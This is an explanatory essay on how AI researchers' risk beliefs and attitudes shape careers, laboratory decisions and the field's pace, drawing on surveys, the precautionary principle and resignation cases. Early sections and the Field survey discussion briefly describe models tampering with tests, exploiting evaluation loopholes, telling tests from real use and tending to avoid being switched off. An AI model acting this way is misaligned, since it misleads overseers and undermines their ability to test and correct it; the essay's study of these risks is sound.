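# How attitudes to risk and caution shape research progress and safety culture in AI research

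## Risk belief, risk attitude and caution

Researchers who develop artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it may become and how much danger is worth accepting for its possible benefits. These disagreements influence which jobs they take, what they publish, how their employers treat safety and how quickly the field moves. To understand the disagreements, readers need to know roughly how the most capable AI systems are built and what people fear from them.

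### How frontier AI is made and what could go wrong

Frontier laboratories are the small number of organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single model may write software, answer scientific questions and summarise contracts. A system's capability is what it is able to do. Capability is uneven, since a model can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easier one.

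A laboratory first trains a model on a very large body of text and other data, which takes enormous computing power, and then refines it. Improvements come increasingly from the refining stage, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts. One of the main refining techniques is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

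The score is only a stand-in for what the designers want. A model rewarded whenever software passes its tests may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, call the pursuit of a flawed objective to an extreme "proxy gaming". Alignment aims to prevent this by making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. Checking whether alignment has succeeded has become harder. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

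The same survey sorts the dangers into three groups. Malicious use covers fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control. ASIS International, a body for security professionals, describes loss of control as a hypothetical situation in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is expensive or even impossible. Systemic risks are risks to the labour market and human autonomy. The gravest possibilities are existential catastrophes, from which humanity could not recover. These include extinction and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, a permanent dystopia.

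Hendrycks and colleagues instead sort risks by cause. Two of their four causes lie with developers rather than with criminals or the machines. These are competition that pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems, and accidents inside organisations that handle safety badly. If they are right, the attitudes of the people developing AI are part of the risk.

### Three notions that come apart

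Discussions of AI danger often run together three things that need separate names.

- **Risk belief** is how likely a person thinks a bad outcome is, and how bad it would be.
- **Risk attitude** is how much risk a person will accept for a given gain, whatever they believe the risk to be.
- **Caution** is giving up speed or capability in order to lower a risk. It is something people or organisations do, not something they feel.

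A small bet illustrates the difference between risk belief and risk attitude. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) offers a choice between a sure loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble loses $19.80 on average, slightly less than the sure loss, but Sunstein says most people would gladly pay the $20. Those who pay and those who gamble both accept the 1% figure, but they differ in their attitude to the risk.

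The decision to build a powerful AI system is similar. Two imaginary researchers, Ana and Ben, both think that their laboratory would run a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone if it built a certain system now, and a 2% chance if it built the system in five years, after more safety work. Ana wants to build now and Ben wants to wait.

Estimating how many people would die during a delay shows how that can happen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a paper on when to launch AI far more able than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that such a system might save many of them. Over five years, that comes to about 310 million deaths. We can suppose, very generously, that a successful system would prevent all of them from its first day, and that 8 billion people are alive now.

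| Expected deaths among people alive today | Build now | Wait five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths during the five years | 0 | 310 million |
| Catastrophe (5% of 8 billion; 2% of those still alive) | 400 million | 154 million |
| Total, every death counted equally | 400 million | 464 million |
| Total, ordinary deaths counted at half | 400 million | 309 million |

Ana counts every death equally, so building now comes out ahead for her. Ben gives a death at the end of an ordinary lifespan half the weight of a death in a catastrophe, so waiting comes out ahead for him, as it would at any weight below about 0.8. They agree on every probability but disagree about the value of the benefits that a delay postpones.

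Ben could also accept Ana's way of counting and still wait. Building now means a 95% chance that the system kills nobody and a 5% chance that it kills everybody. Waiting means a near-certain loss of 310 million people and then a smaller chance of losing the rest. A risk-averse person may prefer waiting even though its expected death toll is higher, much as most people pay Sunstein's $20. Bostrom gives the more personal example of a coin flip that doubles your remaining lifespan on heads and kills you at once on tails, which few people would accept. People have this reluctance to different degrees, and economists have formal ways of measuring it.

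The table's totals depend heavily on its assumptions. If the system prevented only half of the ordinary deaths, building now would lead to about 547 million expected deaths, against 464 million for waiting, and Ana would wait too. The totals also leave out future generations, which Bostrom deliberately sets aside for later work. A person who cares a great deal about those generations would count far more than 8 billion lives lost in an extinction, and so has a much stronger reason to wait. Among people alive today, Bostrom observes that those who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, prefer an earlier launch than those who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose by gambling and less time left. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental work), reaches the related and rather worrying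 conclusion that risks of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to run larger ones.

Public arguments about how fast to develop AI rarely make clear which of these differences is behind them. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, and treats Bostrom's paper as an example of it. He is 58, and writes about the prospect of an AI catastrophe killing him before he reaches 65. Someone who takes that prospect seriously may reject Bostrom's conclusion because he thinks the danger is greater, because he would accept less of it, or for both reasons. More evidence could reduce disagreement about the size of the danger but would do little to change how much danger people are willing to accept.

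A third researcher, Carla, puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%, four times Ana's estimate, but like Ana she builds the system. She expects that if she holds back, a rival will build the same thing just as soon and with no more care, so her restraint would not change the overall risk.

Carla's case shows that people's behaviour doesn't reliably reveal their beliefs. Someone who works at a frontier laboratory may think the danger is small, large but worth the risk, or large but unavoidable. Likewise, a company may delay a model because its leaders fear a catastrophe or because they fear a lawsuit.

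Caution also varies in degree. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies could not rule out, from their testing, that new models would meaningfully help novices to develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. This was cautious, since safeguards cost money and make models somewhat less useful, but much less cautious than withholding the models. Caution about one hazard also does not imply caution about another. Sunstein doubts that whole nations can be ranked by how cautious they are, because Europe took more precautions than the United States over hormones in beef but fewer over mad cow disease. A researcher may likewise be strict about biological weapons and relaxed about loss of control.

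### The precautionary principle

Ana and Ben had probabilities to reason with, but governments often have to decide when nobody has good ones. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed to serious harm. In environmental law, people have argued over the same difficulty for decades under the name of the precautionary principle.

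The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The usual example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, which bars states from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein regards this as a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty first. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that no costly steps should be taken against global warming until it was certain to be serious. The weak form does not specify how much evidence justifies how much action. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm justifies more research, stronger evidence justifies public disclosure of the risk, and still stronger evidence may justify controls.

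Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, no one should act until safety is shown. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998 moved towards this by placing the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. In 2002 an environmental campaigner took the full strong position in testimony to the US Congress, asking for a bar on risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Sunstein borrows a list from the lawyer Richard Stewart that includes intermediate positions, such as keeping a margin of safety below the level of known harm, and requiring the best available safety technology unless the developer can show that the risk is negligible. Ahteensuu (2022), in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the weak–strong distinction is ambiguous and so a poor tool. It is still useful here, provided that a speaker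 states what evidence triggers a response and what the response is.

The strong form would halt work on frontier AI, because it would require proof of safety. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (Shein, 2026) reports that a 40-member scientific panel found that no one can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel also warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities (United Nations, 2026).

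Sunstein objects that such a rule would also forbid the halt. Every course carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that prohibits all unproven risks prohibits every course. His plainest case is the testing of medicines. Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but deprive other patients of good ones, so lives are at stake either way. Similarly, a ban on nuclear power may increase the burning of coal, and costly limits on arsenic in public water may drive households to private wells that contain more of it. In his view, the strong form of the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time and feel a loss from a new technology more keenly than a benefit they never receive. Ben's five-year wait fits this pattern, since a precautionary rule tends to overlook the deaths that waiting could involve, up to 310 million in this case.

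Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle as a rule about who must produce the evidence. Firms bear the burden, so they must research the dangers of what they make. Read this way, the principle is much less open to the charge that it paralyses decisions, because it settles who must do the research beforehand and still allows a decision either way. How open the decision remains depends on how much proof the firm must supply.

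The other reply, which Sunstein himself has developed, is that irreversible harms deserve extra weight. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that when a harm cannot be undone and regulators do not know its size or likelihood, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later. A laboratory can still build its system after waiting five years, but extinction is permanent. This is a serious argument for Ben, with two limits. First, the deaths that occur during the wait are also irreversible. Second, keeping an option open is worthwhile only if something useful happens before it expires. If the risk had still been 5% after five years, Ben would have accepted the losses from delay without making the system any safer.

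When no probabilities are available, some writers go further and recommend "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants it. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, accepts that such uncertainty is real and that AI may be a case of it, but sees serious problems with maximin when removing the worst case would impose high costs and risks, forfeit very large benefits or create new uncertain dangers. Advocates of speed say that a long pause in AI would do all three. So choosing a rule does not resolve the disagreement between Ana and Ben, who would now differ over how much benefit a society may give up to avoid a disaster of unknown probability.

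### Where attitudes act

Such differences can affect AI research in four places. The first is careers, because if people like Ben decline to join frontier laboratories, people like Ana and Carla will staff them. The second is the organisation, where someone's attitude has to prevail when a worrying test result arrives shortly before a planned release. The third is research norms, the shared expectations about what to study and publish, where the boldest researchers may have more influence than typical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a single group can decide for everyone if it thinks the benefits of releasing a dangerous tool outweigh the risks. The fourth is the pace of the whole field, which depends on whether one laboratory's caution slows the others or only lets them get ahead.

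## What AI researchers believe about the stakes

Several teams have asked thousands of AI researchers how dangerous they think AI is and how fast it should advance. The two best-known results seem to conflict. In a 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction. In a 2024 survey, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry about AI. Both surveys predate the large jumps in capability of 2025 and 2026, but they remain the largest records of what researchers have believed, and whatever explains the gap between them will also affect newer surveys.

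### Asking for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the survey team contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered them payment to take part. They received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%.

Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Each respondent also received one of three questions, chosen at random, that asked about extinction more directly.

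| Outcome | Number answering | Share giving it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" long-run effect | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 661 | 51% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% |

The third outcome is one way for the second to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet slightly more people gave it a probability of at least 10%. Different people answered the two questions, and the gap is small enough to be due to chance. Wording clearly affected answers elsewhere. Half the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% probability of being feasible, and their answers put it 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 20 years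 ahead, and their answers implied that it would reach 50% in 34 years.

About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Luye Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and found that the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. So many real researchers would recognise the choice that divided Ana and Ben, between a large gain and a small chance of disaster.

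### Asking for the greatest worry

A team at University College London (UCL) thought that asking for probabilities was the wrong approach. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team invited 99,516 authors of AI papers between 20 June and 22 July 2024, without payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, the share of invited people who started the survey. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey run by the research group AI Impacts, puts the rate at 4% in the group's *FAQ*, a reply to critics. Her figure matches the number of responses the UCL team analysed.

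The UCL researchers asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie in how people use it.

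The 3.4% depends partly on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control", at 4.0%, was counted separately, although many people who worry about extinction do so because they expect to lose control of AI. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" for this reason. There were also small categories for human disempowerment (1.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%). Together the five come to 12% at most, since one answer can count in several categories. That is more than any single category on the list, but merging other categories would enlarge them too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse.

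Even by the broadest count, about one in eight researchers raised a worry of this kind unprompted in 2024, while more than a third in 2023 put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

### Why both results can be true

Carla puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. Asked what worries her most about AI, she may well say criminals using it for fraud, because she is sure that is happening now. She would then add to the high figures in the first survey but not be counted in the 3% in the second, even though she hadn't changed her mind.

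The 2023 respondents' answers suggest that many people answer in this way. Grace and colleagues also showed some of them a list of 11 possible harms and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as faked videos, came top, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Manipulation of public opinion came next, at 79%. These are close to the worries that the UCL respondents volunteered a year later, so the two groups gave fairly similar answers when asked similar questions.

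This explains only part of the puzzle. A 10% chance of human extinction would be far worse, by most ways of counting, than any amount of fraud, so someone who firmly believed in it would presumably name it as their greatest worry. People may worry about what is near and certain rather than multiply probabilities by deaths. Many respondents may also have had no settled belief about extinction and given a number only because the form required one.

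There is some evidence for the second explanation. Grace and colleagues described Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In addition, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers can apparently accept that a catastrophe is possible and carry on much as before. The number who report a 10% risk is therefore a poor guide to how many will act on it in their careers or laboratories.

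The open question has the opposite weakness. It allows only one main worry, so a researcher who gives extinction a 20% chance but worries more about dictatorship isn't counted in the existential-risk category. The 3% is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers put existential risk first, but it doesn't measure how many take it seriously.

### The dispute over the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that, given this assumption, almost any answer could support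 an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey because its questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Some critics pointed to AI Impacts' funders, several of which promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with existential risk from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are.

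Grace replied to Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should measure this. In the later FAQ, she notes that half the respondents considered everyday dangers such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. She also argues that governments already act on guesses about the future when they decide to speed up or restrain a technology, so the guesses of well-informed people are worth having.

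The results partly address Dietterich's complaint about the assumption of high-level machine intelligence. The three direct questions about extinction did not require this assumption, and slightly larger shares of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on them than on the question that did. The assumption is therefore unlikely to have produced the high figures.

His broader worry about prompting is harder to dismiss. In one experiment, which Grace and colleagues discuss, Ezra Karger's team gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, before asking about the risk of extinction from AI. The graduates' answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who saw no examples. AI Impacts replies that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who thinks the risk is one in a million would naturally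 enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. The point about 5% seems right, but an effect anywhere near this size would still make the exact figures unreliable. The survey is good evidence that AI researchers in 2023 had no shared confidence that AI would be safe, but it is weak evidence of how large the danger is.

The phrase "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers very different futures. AI Impacts acknowledges that respondents may have been thinking mostly of disempowerment or other disasters, and that describing the results as a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

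### Who answers

A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for error in principle. If Grace and colleagues had written to 100 people, 15 would have answered, and about six of those would have given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The true share among all 100 could then be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 85 people who didn't answer agreed with those six, to 91%, if all of them did. The UCL survey had a lower response rate, which leaves even more room for error. How far the true figures are from the published ones depends on whether people's views affected their decision to answer.

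AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that activists worried about AI did not skew its 2023 survey by much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, which suggests that few left in protest at the questions. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, which activists rushing to take part cannot explain.

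Although this result makes the sample look more representative, it also makes the forecast look less informed. If people who barely remember thinking about a question give the same median answer as everyone else, their answer cannot draw on much expertise.

Some biases remain. Women were about a third less likely than average to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, though they made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. Researchers with a first degree from Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, objected that the six venues left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior people would be keener to reply, but seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome.

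A poll from February 2026 shows that selection can have a much larger effect. The organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause, before 2100. The 59 people who allowed publication of their answers gave a median of 25%, five times the usual median from 2023, with individual answers from 5% to 95%. People who consider the danger negligible rarely come to lead organisations that exist to reduce it, so the poll is informative about that community but almost useless as a guide to AI researchers in general.

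Choosing other experts can instead lower the figure. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which Karger's team asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts gave a median of 3%, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 0.38%.

### Does learning the arguments cause concern?

If researchers worry more once they know the arguments for danger, then teaching those arguments could make the whole field more cautious. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for a connection in a survey of 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

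Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from safety research. One was scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Some 58% had at most heard of it. Another was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Some 63% had at most heard of this idea, and about a fifth knew it at least fairly well.

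People familiar with AI safety research were less likely to dismiss the danger. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

However, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate catastrophic risks was weak, at −0.23 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation). Familiarity had almost no correlation with agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, perhaps because 77% of the sample agreed. Since 43% also thought that people overstate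 such risks, at least a fifth of the sample accepted both statements.

Even a strong correlation between familiarity with alignment and worry about AI would not show which came first. A student who fears an AI catastrophe has a good reason to read about alignment, and may then take a job in it. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a fellowship on the subject. They knew the vocabulary from their work and were much more worried than the rest, so this small group could account for much of the correlation. Expecting human-level AI may also explain both the reading and the worry, since it gives people more reason to study the dangers and to fear them. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought human-level AI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as a main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

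As part of his study, Field ran an experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI, included for comparison. Because the assignment was random, worried people could not choose the alarming texts. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but too little to distinguish from chance.

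This is evidence against the idea that a brief encounter with the arguments converts people, but it is much less informative about longer study. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per reading if they divided evenly, so only a fairly large change would have been noticeable. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes is also very different from taking a course or spending a year among colleagues who discuss the subject.

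Better data would be rather expensive to collect. A university with more applicants than places for a course on AI safety could choose among them by lottery, then compare the views of those admitted and those rejected a year or two later. Researchers could also be surveyed every year to see whether their reading comes before or after their concern. Surveys at a single event are less useful. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study at Harvard University, has measurements from before and after people heard the arguments, but people who choose to attend may be unusually open to them.

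For now, the evidence fits a mixture of the two explanations, and nobody has shown that teaching researchers about AI safety makes them much more worried.

### How fast researchers want to go

Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. They told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes Carla's reason for pressing on, since no rival could overtake a laboratory that slowed down. Of the respondents, 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster, so slightly more people wanted to speed up than to slow down. Seventy percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. Many researchers evidently saw no conflict between more safety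 work and rapid progress.

Field found a similar division over when to build artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Overall, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. In industry, 36% wanted it as fast as possible, while three-quarters of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". Both groups were small, with 18 people in industry and about ten safety researchers.

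How fast people want AI developed depends on both their risk beliefs and their risk attitudes, and these answers cannot separate the two. Guessing which one explains an answer is unsafe, because UCL respondents who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely than others both to worry about existential risk or alignment and to want AI developed as quickly as possible. To learn about risk attitude, survey designers would have to ask each researcher how likely a catastrophe is and how high a chance of one they would accept for a stated benefit.

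Support among AI researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023, when 35% of those surveyed preferred slower progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The rise is plausible, given how much more capable AI has become, but the comparison is rough because the 2023 question was about AI progress in general. A person may want to restrain frontier systems while welcoming faster work on medical imaging. A repeat of the 2023 survey with the same wording would be a better test. AI Impacts ran one in 2024, but its FAQ still lists the results as "coming soon".

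### The missing survey of frontier laboratories

None of these surveys singles out the people who build the most capable models. Among industry researchers in the 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also at least 5%. The UCL team found that industry and university researchers were about equally likely to put existential risk first, although industry researchers more often said that the public worries too much about AI. But "industry" ranges from frontier laboratories to companies that use AI to sort parcels. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues expect company secrecy to make researchers' views harder to collect.

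*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is the nearest thing to a study of frontier staff. It reports interviews, held in August and September 2025, with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in capability. This hints that people who work on frontier systems expect those systems to have larger effects, good or bad, but 25 hand-picked interviewees cannot show how common any view is among thousands of employees.

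Public statements cannot show how widely staff at frontier laboratories share concerns about AI. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports one prominent researcher's fear of losing control of AI "in the very near term". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for tools to slow development if necessary, was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. The signatures show that concern exists inside these companies, but colleagues who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the text. Nobody appears to have published an anonymous survey that invites a random sample of frontier laboratory staff. Until someone does, the beliefs of these staff will be harder to establish than those of AI researchers at large.

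## Working on a technology one thinks dangerous

There is no good survey of frontier laboratory staff, so the jobs researchers take and leave are some of the best evidence about their attitudes. This evidence is hard to interpret because people who agree about the danger often make opposite choices. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of what it was building. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed at the company.

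### Where worried researchers go

Researchers who take the danger of AI seriously have more to weigh than pay and interest when choosing a job, and they have made different choices. Hubinger does safety work inside a frontier laboratory. Coxon did capability work on pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded a new company. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Miles Brundage left OpenAI's policy research team the same year and later founded AVERI, which aims to audit laboratories from outside. His case appears in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about New York Magazine's interviews with eight former laboratory employees.

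How dangerous people think AI is only partly explains where they choose to work. Someone who thinks careful engineering can prevent a catastrophe has a reason to do safety work, while someone who thinks only outside pressure will restrain the companies has a reason to join a government or an auditor. People who distrust the existing laboratories but expect the technology to arrive regardless may start their own. Those who think speed is the main danger may leave. Tolerance for risk also matters, since two people could both put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and only one of them accept a job advancing AI capabilities.

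### The argument for joining a frontier laboratory

The usual case for joining a frontier laboratory despite the danger has three premises:

1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. A careful person inside the laboratory lowers the risk.
3. That benefit exceeds the harm from the speed the person adds.

The careers charity 80,000 Hours considers AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) weighs these considerations and makes no general recommendation for or against joining, but it advises against most work whose main effect is to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI.

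The first premise, that the work would continue anyway, is plausible for one person because several rich companies are competing and no single refusal will stop them. It is much weaker for researchers as a group. If all the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* refused to work, their companies could hardly ignore it. Each of them may be right about their own refusal, but partly because the others reason the same way and keep working.

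The premise must also cover when the technology would be built. Ana and Ben both thought that waiting five years would cut the risk from 5% to 2%, so the fact that someone would eventually build the system gives them no reason to build it now. The argument works only if someone else would build it about as soon and with no more care. Whether a whole company's restraint would slow its rivals is a separate question about racing.

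### Would someone else do the job?

The argument from replaceability applies the first premise to a single job: if I turn it down, someone else will do it, so my taking it changes little. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave a well-known version in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who needs work, can get a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more zealously.

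The argument is weaker than it looks when laboratories are short of talent. Suppose Carla would do 100 units of capability work a year and the next-best candidate would do 80.

| What happens to the job and the runner-up | Work that Carla adds to the field |
|---|---|
| The runner-up takes the job if Carla declines, and otherwise leaves the field | 20 units |
| The same, but with a 50% chance that the laboratory leaves the job unfilled if Carla declines | 60 units |
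| The runner-up takes the job if Carla declines, and otherwise fills a post at a rival that would have stayed empty | 100 units |

According to 80,000 Hours, high salaries and fast hiring suggest that talent is a substantial bottleneck, which makes the lower rows more realistic. The guide adds that a job offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line. A skilled recruit to a capability team therefore probably speeds up its work.

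Replaceability also casts doubt on the second premise. If another candidate could do Carla's capability work nearly as well, the same may be true of her safety work. She adds almost no speed but a good deal of safety only if she differs from the runner-up more in caution than in skill, as George does from his rival, or if she takes a job that few others can do. 80,000 Hours thinks many safety jobs are like this, because they require both technical skill and a detailed understanding of the risks.

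Some people would refuse to join even if they expected joining to do more good than harm. Williams thought that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, which a calculation of overall results leaves out. 80,000 Hours likewise sees a strong common-sense moral case against doing harmful work that someone else would have done anyway. People who judge actions only by their results will reject this objection. For those who accept it, the safety benefit would have to outweigh both the wrong of doing harmful work and the harm of speeding up the technology.

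### What a careful person can change

A careful employee can lower the risk by doing safety research or by influencing the company's decisions. The evidence for the first is better.

The main reason to do safety research inside a laboratory is that employees can study stronger models than outsiders can, with more computing power and better knowledge of how the company trained them. A method that controls a weak model may fail on a more capable one. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, writes that insofar as there is a plan for alignment, it is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to train their successors better than people can. Testing such a plan requires systems near the frontier.

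People can also get some access without working for an AI company. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) describes Anthropic assembling transcripts of its models' behaviour to share with METR, an independent evaluator. While preparing them, the company found an incident it had missed. Outside researchers can do valuable work with such access, but the company decides what to give them and when, so the reply about access is still reasonable.

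There is less evidence that careful people can change a company's direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, tried to change the company from within. According to 虎嗅网, he found that the leadership listened attentively, agreed and then did nothing. David Robinson, who had more formal influence, led work on OpenAI's safety framework and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 frontier releases, but resigned in 2026. He said staff were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had little time to consider fundamental changes.

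Both men chose to leave the employers they describe, and people who succeeded in changing a decision may still work there and be unable to discuss it. Even so, 80,000 Hours advises against joining a company mainly to influence its culture. A worried recruit is more likely to do useful research than to persuade executives to delay a release.

### How much speed is too much?

The third premise compares two quantities that nobody can measure well. Safety researchers can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, is widely considered an alignment technique, but it also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field.

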